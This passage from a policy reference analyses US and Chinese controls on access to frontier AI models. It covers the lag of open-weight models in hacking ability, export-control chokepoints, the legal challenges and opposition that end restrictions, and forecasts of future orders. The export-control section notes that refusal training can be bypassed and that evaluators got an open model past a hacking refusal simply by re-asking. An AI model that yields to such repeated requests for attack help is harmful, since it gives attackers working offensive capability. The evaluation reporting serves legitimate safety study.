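Smith also wants cloud companies to verify who buys computing power, and the government is already moving in that direction. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warned that it may add countries to the licence requirement and punish governments that tolerate evasion. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, and those from companies may reveal enforcement problems that BIS has not made public.

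In early December there was no public sign of another order against a named model. There was almost none on 11 June either, so the lack of a sign is a reason to lower the forecast only slightly.

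## What slows or reverses controls on access?

Some restrictions end within weeks, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did, while others last for decades, as the encryption controls did. Free substitutes, lost sales, lawsuits and political opposition can all end a restriction early. Some commentators think these pressures weaken controls in the long run, while others think government control grows even as individual orders come and go.

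### Erosion or accumulation

People who expect controls to erode point to competition. They argue that when a government takes a model away from paying customers, those customers turn to developers in other countries, and within months anyone can download a model that does what the restricted one did. The control then protects nobody but still burdens the company and its customers, who lobby and sue until officials drop it. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* applied this argument to Anthropic's models in June 2026. It took a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that governments could no longer keep strong hacking tools from malicious users. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) concludes that governments should abandon export controls that miss their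 aims and have serious side effects.

People who expect controls to accumulate reply that officials can withdraw an order and keep the powers that let them issue it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the June controls without giving up the legal theory behind them. Anthropic's promises to officials outlasted the order, as did the government's say over who may use Mythos 5. Secrecy protects such arrangements because people can't object to requests they don't know about. Agencies have a reason to ask for more power after each attack or leak, and nothing prompts them to give it up in a quiet year. Reddy's prediction that the voluntary US scheme will move towards compulsion fits this view.

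The two camps disagree partly because one counts the restrictions in force and the other counts the powers that officials could use at short notice.

### How far open models trail

A substitute weakens a control only if it can do what officials are worried about. Open-weight models are close behind closed ones in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a common index to when a developer published the weights of a model that matched it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

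That figure is probably too low, because developers may reach a score privately before they release anything. *How far behind are open models?* also compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private, so developers cannot train on them.

Officials restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of hacking, where open models trail closed ones by more than they do in general. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this gap in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks that each test one skill, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry, of the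 research group Epoch AI, found a similar gap in October for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's earlier estimates of the general gap appear in *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
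| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |

Risky Business was too early in June. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after Commerce cut off Anthropic's models, but the US testing body CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. In a joint British and American test in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

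The argument became much stronger in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Moonshot's newer model had equalled Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been free to download since 4 November. Even if Commerce had kept Mythos 5 from foreigners until then, a foreign hacker could have downloaded a comparable model 145 days after the order.

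A delay of that length may still be useful. AISI treats the gap as time for people with access to the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers have similar models.

It is unclear how much harm open models will do. Lambert (2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*) had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the first Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached that level and little had visibly changed. By the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws, he largely stood by this but was nervous. Epoch AI had just shown that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

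### Where export controls could still work

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall them, filter requests or ban users. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that users can bypass this safeguard by retraining the model or tricking it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by asking again.

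Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. There are four plausible candidates:

- **Training the next model.** Limits on chips and rented computing slow a rival's future models, though they do nothing about files already online.
- **Distillation.** Officials could require developers to refuse customers who collect answers in bulk.
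- **The moment before publication.** Commerce could send an American developer a letter forbidding it to publish a model's weights. For Chinese models, only Beijing can do this.
- **Running the model.** A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, or about 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most people would have to rent those, and a government could order hosting companies not to offer a particular model.

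The last of these is the weakest. The November rule on remote computing applies only above about 760 H100s, so a foreign company could run many copies of such a model without a licence. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

Developers sometimes hold back voluntarily. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Two weeks is short compared with a gap of several months, and AISI's result suggests that Moonshot's model still has a lot of hacking ability.

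### The August exemption for open models

The US review framework of August 2026 excludes open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it was aimed at the top products of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the text, so the exemption's exact wording is unknown.

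Industry had campaigned hard that summer. According to Tech Policy Press, it was responding to hints from some officials that they would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. Commentators outside the industry also made a strategic case. Just Security argued that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models whatever Washington does, so shutting down American ones would send these users to Chinese suppliers.

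Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt open models from safety requirements. On risk alone, this is the better argument, because officials can have a hosted model withdrawn but can't withdraw an open model once its files are published. Yet the framework's reviews cover only hosted models.

It has become harder for officials to say, as they could in August, that open models are less capable. On 1 December Amazon, whose warning had set off the June order, published the weights of its Ergo model, which Raschka's index puts level with Fable 5. The index measures general ability, so Ergo may be much worse at hacking. But Chris McGuire pointed out that the logic of the June order would rule out any open model as capable as Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to be such a model, and no US restriction on it had become public by early December.

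The Biden administration's January 2025 control on model weights also exempted published ones. *The open-weight paradox* points out that this left most open-source development outside the rule. Two administrations that agreed on little else in AI policy both left open weights unrestricted, which is good evidence that this limit on control is durable.

### What the June order cost

Anthropic does not appear to have published how much it lost over the 18 days or how many people lost access. The lost revenue was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order arrived and customers could use older Claude models instead.

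The direct cost therefore probably explains little about why the order ended so soon. Nvidia warned in 2022 that it might lose $400 million in sales to China, and the government kept the chip controls anyway. In June, the complaints came from a different group, American companies and security experts who had lost a tool they wanted. More than 80 of them objected within two days.

A slower effect of sudden cutoffs may matter more, because each one gives customers another reason to move to models that the US government cannot control. A business that builds its product on a hosted model now knows that officials can switch the model off in an afternoon. AISI says one benefit of open models is that no provider can change or retire them. Open models are also cheaper. One attempt at AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

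Business pressure more often narrows a rule than defeats it. In its November rule on remote computing, BIS exempted the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use, saying they pose less of a threat. Chinese companies could keep renting chips to recommend products and videos, while the restriction on training advanced models stayed.

### What a free-speech challenge could stop

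The judges who sided with Daniel Bernstein in 1999 treated source code as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether courts would treat model weights the same way, but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. A First Amendment challenge would be much more likely to succeed against some measures than others.

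| Measure | Prospects of a free-speech challenge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to publish a research paper | Strong | The State Department dropped its claim over Bernstein's paper after he sued |
| Licence to publish source code | Fairly strong | Two appeals courts treated source code as speech, though one withdrew its ruling |
| Licence to publish weights | Uncertain | Nobody writes or reads weights to express ideas |
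| Order cutting off a hosted model | Weak | Officials can call it a limit on a service, and can lift it before a judge rules |
| Request that a company accepts | Very weak | There is no order to strike down |
| Limits on chips or rented computing | Very weak | They restrict equipment |

Courts are also slow. Commerce lifted the June order before a judge could rule on Legion LegalTech's suit. A judge can suspend an order within days, but courts hesitate to do that when the government cites national security.

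Even a successful lawsuit might not end a control. An administration that lost on the grounds the Bernstein judges gave could write the missing criteria, deadlines and court review into a new rule. Developers could then see the test and appeal against a refusal, but the licence requirement would be much harder to overturn. Litigation is more likely to change the terms of a general rule than to prevent one.

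### Opposition at home and abroad

Left and right have united more readily against secrecy about controls than against the controls themselves. According to Stan, more than 25 organisations signed the September letter about the August framework, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They asked the White House to publish the rules, a request that groups wanting stricter rules could also support.

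Controls aimed at China meet almost no resistance in Congress, where only 22 House members voted against the Remote Access Security Act. Some security commentators object, but this has had little visible effect on votes. An article in Lawfare, written soon after the June order, called it a fallacy that the United States stays ahead by keeping its best models from rivals.

Allies' one clear success came in May 2025, when their protests and the industry's led the Trump administration to shelve the AI Diffusion Rule. They had much less influence in June 2026. Britain's own testers lost access along with everyone else, and there is no public sign that foreign complaints sped up the models' return.

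Allied governments also do not always want looser rules. Castro notes that British and Australian law already lets officials compel technology companies to help them, and that a similar Canadian bill passed the Senate on 3 December. If the National Security Agency (NSA) presses ahead with limits on AI code-breaking, these governments may well support it.

### Which powers outlast a control

People who expect controls to erode often cite encryption, but later events in that case support their opponents. The United States gave up most of its export controls on encryption in 2000, after officials lost the public argument, but the government continued its efforts in secret. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks exposed NSA work to weaken encryption, including by influencing a federal standard for generating keys. The standards agency then withdrew that method.

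Satellite imagery followed a similar course. The 2020 rule took away officials' power to switch off ordinary commercial satellites, but in 2026 Planet Labs withheld its pictures of the Middle East because officials asked it to. Agencies' published powers shrank in both cases, which counts against the idea that agencies keep everything. However, they kept their influence over a few companies, which they could use without a rule.

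The claim that every incident leads to more control is weaker. The flaws revealed in October 2026 alarmed the whole software industry, and an open model at the earlier Mythos level was already circulating, yet no new limit on public access to AI models had followed by early December. Restrictions on code-breaking did appear, but in response to advances in mathematics.

### When each view would prove right

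A control is more likely to erode than to last if it removes something that Americans already use and that an open model will match within months. Officials face complaints from voters and companies, while the control protects less each month as open models catch up. This depends on the US government continuing to exempt open weights and on Chinese developers continuing to publish them with Beijing's consent. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has already restricted some of its newest model's abilities to selected institutions. If others do the same with hacking, open models could fall a year or more behind hosted ones in the abilities that worry officials, and a control on a hosted model could last that long.

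Controls are more likely to accumulate when the people who lose access are foreign, as with the chip controls, or when the public never had the ability in question, as with the pause in code-breaking research. Better identity checks would extend the first case to hosted models by letting companies cut off only foreign users. If Anthropic had been able to do that in June, American users would have had little to complain about, and the order could have lasted for years.

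An attack that investigators traced to an open model would put the two views in direct conflict. Restricting hosted American models would not affect the copy the attackers used, so officials would have to end the exemption or accept that they could not respond with a control on access. A less visible test would come if an American developer wanted to publish the weights of a model above the NSA's threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon's Ergo was already such a model, because the threshold is secret.

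## How likely is each next step, and how soon?

Until June 2026, forecasters gave a US restriction on hosted AI models almost no chance. Afterwards they overestimated the chance of another formal order, at least so far, and underestimated how much officials could get by asking.

### What forecasters expected before the June order

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred asked: *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* (2023) before 2026? By October 2025, the combined estimate was 18%. Forecasters gave a 1.9% chance that the US would restrict foreign access to some AI programming interfaces by the same deadline.

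The usual way to grade such a forecast is a Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The 1.9% forecast scores 0.0004 because no restriction came in 2025. But the order to Anthropic arrived less than six months after the deadline, so the excellent score for 2025 was a poor guide to the following year.

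Two other crowds did well for the same reason. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered broad new controls on chips, cloud access or model weights between May and December 2025. The final forecast was 5%, and the government introduced none. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* stood at 21% in June 2025, and neither government required such licenses by the end of the year.

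Forecasters also got a harder question right. As of December 2024, the 13 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* gave an 89% chance of restrictions for at least some recipients. The Biden administration issued its control on model weights a few weeks later. By October 2025 that forecast had reached 90%, while the forecast on generative AI software was at 18%. These forecasts are hard to reconcile unless forecasters were guessing how a moderator would classify a rule that the government had issued but never enforced.

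The best-known scenarios were right about the government's interest but less accurate about its methods. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. Officials were heavily involved by 2026, but through customer lists, testing and requests to private companies. In *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story about an AI race with China, export controls apply mostly to chips. The Memo's *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (2026) calls the June order more aggressive than anything in that scenario.

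### Betting on the end of the suspension

The June cutoff set off a burst of real-money betting. In mid-June, traders on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, gave a 57% chance that Fable 5 would return before 1 July. According to Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic restore Fable 5 access for US customers?* (2026), that figure later fell as low as 20%, with sharp drops on 19, 21 and 22 June.

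Prices on Polymarket, a rival exchange, also fell. CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) gives a 49% chance on 16 June that the ban would end by 30 June, and the same contract was at 29.5% a day later. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) gives 41% on 24 June for a separate contract on US customers' access. Another contract, due to settle on 3 July, rose by about 75 points to 99% in the 24 hours to the afternoon of 1 July, so on the morning that Lutnick withdrew the controls, traders gave the model only about a 24% chance of returning within three days.

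| Forecast | Made | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US restricts foreign access to AI interfaces before 2026 (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 1.9% | No | 0.00 |
| Broad new US controls, May to December 2025 (RAND) | End of 2025 | 5% | No | 0.00 |
| US or Californian licence to train large models before 2026 (Manifold) | June 2025 | 21% | No | 0.04 |
| Ban on foreign use ends by 30 June (Polymarket) | 16 June 2026 | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |
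| Ban on foreign use ends by 30 June (Polymarket) | 17 June 2026 | 29.5% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Fable 5 back before 1 July (Kalshi) | Mid-June 2026 | 57% | No | 0.32 |
| Fable 5 back before 10 July (Kalshi) | Mid-June 2026 | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Fable 5 back before 17 July (Kalshi) | Mid-June 2026 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| Fable 5 back for US customers by 30 June (Polymarket) | 24 June 2026 | 41% | No | 0.17 |
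| Fable 5 back by 3 July (Polymarket) | 30 June 2026 | About 24% | Yes | 0.58 |

The seven June forecasts have an average score of 0.29, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. They are weak evidence about markets in general because they all concern one event and some of the markets were very small (the Polymarket contract on foreign use had 93 traders on 16 June). A difference of one day can also change how a contract resolves. Lutnick ended the ban on 30 June and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so one contract with a 30 June deadline resolved yes and another resolved no.

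FutureSearch (2026), a company that sells forecasts, did better. On 20 June its median date for American customers to regain access was 2 July, one day after they actually did. On 23 June it moved the median to 9 July and predicted that foreigners would probably not regain access in 2026, but they regained it on the same day as Americans. Both the market prices and FutureSearch's median moved away from the right answer in the days after Politico reported a coming deal.

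### Forecasts of the next order

Five days after the order, Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) gave a 52% chance that the government would restrict another American model by binding action before 2027. An automated trader argued for 70%. No such action had become public by early December, so the market's estimate was probably far too high. FutureSearch estimated a 12% chance that a developer other than Anthropic would receive a comparable order by the end of 2026.

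The same traders underestimated informal pressure. On 17 June Manifold showed a 20% chance that OpenAI would delay or withdraw a model at the government's demand in 2026. Nine days later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers. Whoever wrote the question will decide whether that counts, and has promised not to be legalistic. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* stood higher, at 40%, even though its terms exclude voluntary compliance.

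### Six questions

The six questions cover events from 10 December 2026 and have two deadlines, the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. They share these rules, some of which come from Manifold's market on the next order:

- An order counts when an agency issues it, even if officials later withdraw it. A published rule counts on the day companies must start to comply, which would exclude the January 2025 control on weights.
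- Proposals, drafts, requests and controls on chips or rented computing do not count.
- The evidence must be an official publication, confirmation by the developer, or reports from two established news organisations.
- Evidence that emerges within a year after a deadline still counts, because an order can stay secret for months.

The probabilities are this reference's own estimates. Their ranges are wide because the record contains only one order, which leaves the right base rate uncertain.

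| Question | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | What would move it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another binding US order on a named model | 20–35% | 40–60% | A developer openly refuses a government request |
| A published US rule licensing hosted access | 7–15% | 15–30% | The Remote Access Security Act becomes law |
| A US statute requiring approval before release | 2–5% | 10–20% | An AI-enabled attack kills people or stops essential services |
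| A US limit on publishing weights | 4–10% | 15–25% | Investigators trace a serious attack to an American open model |
| A US rule excluding ordinary citizens from a class of models | 1–3% | 4–10% | The NSA's clearance proposal becomes a condition for using a model |
| A Chinese ban on publishing or exporting leading models | 3–8% | 10–20% | A Chinese model becomes the world's best at hacking |

### Another binding order on a named model

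This question resolves Yes if a US agency issues a legally binding order that limits who may use a named general-purpose model from an American developer. The model may be on sale or still in testing, and a new order about an Anthropic model counts.

With a prior of one order in five years, the hazard-rate method gives 20% to 29% by the end of 2027 and 44% to 58% by the end of 2029. The lower figures start from the 2022 chip rule and the higher ones from the announcement of Mythos. FutureSearch gave 12% by the end of 2026 and 30% by the end of 2027, which implies a similar chance of about 20% (18 ÷ 88) for 2027 if 2026 ends without an order. Including Anthropic, the only company that has received such an order, should raise that 20% by several points.

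Developers' current cooperation is the main factor slowing new government controls, because it leaves officials with less to order. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A White House task force has set a 31 December deadline for developers to hire outside safety auditors.

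Better customer checks, by contrast, make a new export order more likely, because the order would probably disrupt fewer American users. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic gives its newest Mythos models only to vetted American organisations and could now probably keep Fable running for Americans under such an order.

A company's refusal would change the estimate more than any speech or bill. In June, Anthropic refused and received an order, while OpenAI agreed and, as far as is publicly known, received none. Two cases are limited evidence, but a public refusal over a model with strong hacking or code-breaking ability would justify a forecast above 50% that an order would follow within a month.

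New laws could let more agencies issue an order. A bipartisan bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies.

### A published rule licensing hosted access

This question resolves Yes if a US agency publishes a rule requiring developers to get a licence before giving some group of users access to a hosted model. The rule must apply to more than one developer. A rule that covered only customers in China would qualify.

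BIS has published one rule on models themselves since October 2022, its control on model weights. At that rate, the chance of another rule on models is about 22% by the end of 2027 and 52% by the end of 2029. Perhaps a third to a half of such rules would cover hosted access, so the chance of a rule that does is roughly 7% to 11% by the end of 2027 and 17% to 26% by the end of 2029.

A rule limited to China is the most likely version, since OpenAI and Anthropic already block most Chinese customers. BIS usually issues rules without proposing them first, so the lack of a proposal in December 2026 is little evidence about whether a rule will come in 2027. The main obstacle is the agency's past advice on remote use. If the Remote Access Security Act passed, it would remove that obstacle, and the estimate for 2029 should roughly double.

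Old forecasting questions show why the wording needs care. RAND's later question, *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), ran until 31 July 2026, so it was open throughout the June episode. It required controls that "apply broadly" and were not limited to one company, so the order to Anthropic could not have settled it.

### A statute requiring approval before release

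The question resolves Yes if a federal law makes it illegal to release some class of general-purpose models without the government's prior approval. The law counts once it is enacted, even if the requirement takes effect later. A law that requires only testing or audits does not count.

Congress had three serious bills in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

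| Bill | Approval before release? | Who tests | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Yes | Independent organisations | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Government staff inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Trahan) | No binding federal standards | Independent organisations | The least prescriptive |

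Only the MONITOR Act clearly meets the question's terms. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. On the looser question of whether Congress will give any official the power to block a release, a reasonable estimate is about 4–8% by the end of 2027 and 20–35% by the end of 2029.

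In April 2026, the Manifold market *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* stood at 44% for a licence by 2028. After the June order, Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) stood at 35% for a binding law or final rule that year. One automated trader estimated the chance at 15% to 18%, because an agency would normally have had to propose a rule already to finalise it in time. No such law or rule had appeared by early December.

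President Trump has little reason to sign a licensing law and can veto one until January 2029. Industry might accept one in exchange for something it wants more, such as a federal override of state AI laws. The Senate draft that Stan described in September also includes such an override, but the three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Much of the probability for 2029 comes from the first year of the next presidency.

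### A limit on publishing weights

This resolves Yes if a US rule, law or order prohibits an American developer from publishing the weights of a general-purpose model, or requires it to get a licence first. An order to a single company counts.

A commenter on Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models* argued that the question should resolve Yes because of the January 2025 rule. That rule exempted published weights, so a limit on publication would be a new step.

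The case for this step has also weakened. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the leading models in 2026, according to an article in Lawfare. Officials who wanted to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation would gain little from restricting one American company unless its model were well ahead of the Chinese ones.

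A single letter is therefore more likely than a general rule, and it would probably go to a company about to publish a model that is unusually good at hacking or code-breaking. The estimate accounts for the possibility of an attack traced to an open model, after which pressure to act could outweigh doubts about whether acting would help.

### Excluding ordinary citizens from a class of models

The question resolves Yes only if a binding US rule, law or standing order stops the general public in the United States from using models above some level of ability while approved organisations may use them. The restriction must stay in force for 180 days. A ban on models because they come from China does not count, and neither does a developer's own decision to limit access.

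That last condition excludes what already happens. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Kalshi's market on a public release of Mythos paid nothing because only a small set of vetted organisations could use the model. Another Kalshi market, on Anthropic's next Mythos-class model, paid out the same day because Fable 5.1 met its terms.

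The public already lacks access to the best version of at least one model, and officials help choose who gets it. There is about a 75–90% chance that at least one leading American developer will still be restricting access this way at the end of 2027. The estimate for a formal rule is low because officials would gain little from one. It would add a published test and a target for lawsuits, and they need neither. That estimate is not a forecast of whether the public will have the strongest models.

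### A Chinese ban on leading models

This resolves Yes if China adopts a binding rule that bans developers from publishing, or transferring abroad, the weights of models among the world's ten most capable. Neither a licence requirement nor a block on foreigners' use of Chinese apps counts. The October draft does not restrict foreigners' use of those apps.

The draft has an 80–90% chance of taking effect by the end of 2027, since China adopted both earlier drafts in the same series within about a year. It would ban exports of models trained on "core data" and restrict models of any size trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Officials could interpret those data categories broadly to block a particular release without adopting a general ban.

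Beijing benefits from the worldwide use of Chinese models, and the state-linked account that explained the draft stressed that most AI technology would stay free to export. Beijing's incentives would change if a Chinese developer had the strongest hacking model in the world, because Chinese officials would face the same choice American officials faced over Mythos. The July talks about unreleased models suggest that the easiest response would be an unannounced instruction to the company, in which case this question would still resolve No.

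### How long would a restriction last?

The same kinds of control have lasted for very different lengths of time, depending mostly on whom they affected. These figures are also this reference's own estimates.

| Type of restriction | Median length | Chance that it lasts over a year |
|---|---|---|
| US order that cuts off Americans as well | About a month | 5–10% |
| US order that reaches only foreigners | About a year | 40–60% |
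| Published US rule, once companies must comply | Over four years | 80–90% |
| US request that a company accepts | One to three months | 10–25% |

The June order supports the first figure, and the chip controls support the third. A published rule is much less likely to last if companies have not yet adjusted to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shelved the AI Diffusion Rule after four months. It suspended its half-ownership rule of September 2025 after six weeks, around the time China suspended its rare earth controls. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the half-ownership rule on hold until 10 January 2027, more than 15 months after the rule was published.

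The length of an order matters to any business that depends on a model, because short orders make the risk on a given day far smaller than the risk over a year. If orders arrive at a rate of 0.29 a year and last two months on average, the chance that one is in force on a given day is about 5%. FutureSearch estimated a 5–6% chance that a government restriction on Anthropic's Mythos-class models will be in force on 21 May 2027, and a 92% chance that at least one such model will be on sale that day.

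Falling costs should make restrictions on a specific ability end sooner. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models what happens after a developer first demonstrates an ability. In the model, the ability gets cheaper to reproduce and more people find it worth acquiring, so the number who want it increasingly exceeds the number the government will tolerate having it. Officials must then spend more on enforcement or give up. For hacking ability, the current lag of open models suggests that officials will face this choice within a year.

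### Orders that never become public

If the government issues an order in secret, several of these questions could resolve No when the true answer is Yes. If half of all binding orders stayed secret, a 20–35% chance of a public one by the end of 2027 would mean a 36–58% chance that the government had issued at least one, public or secret.

The question about weights is the hardest to settle from public evidence. If a government letter stops a company from publishing a model's weights, the only visible sign is that the release doesn't happen, and developers postpone releases for many ordinary reasons.

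Allowing a year for late evidence helps somewhat, since a congressional subpoena or a company filing could reveal an order. But an order that both the company and the government wanted to hide could stay secret past the deadline.
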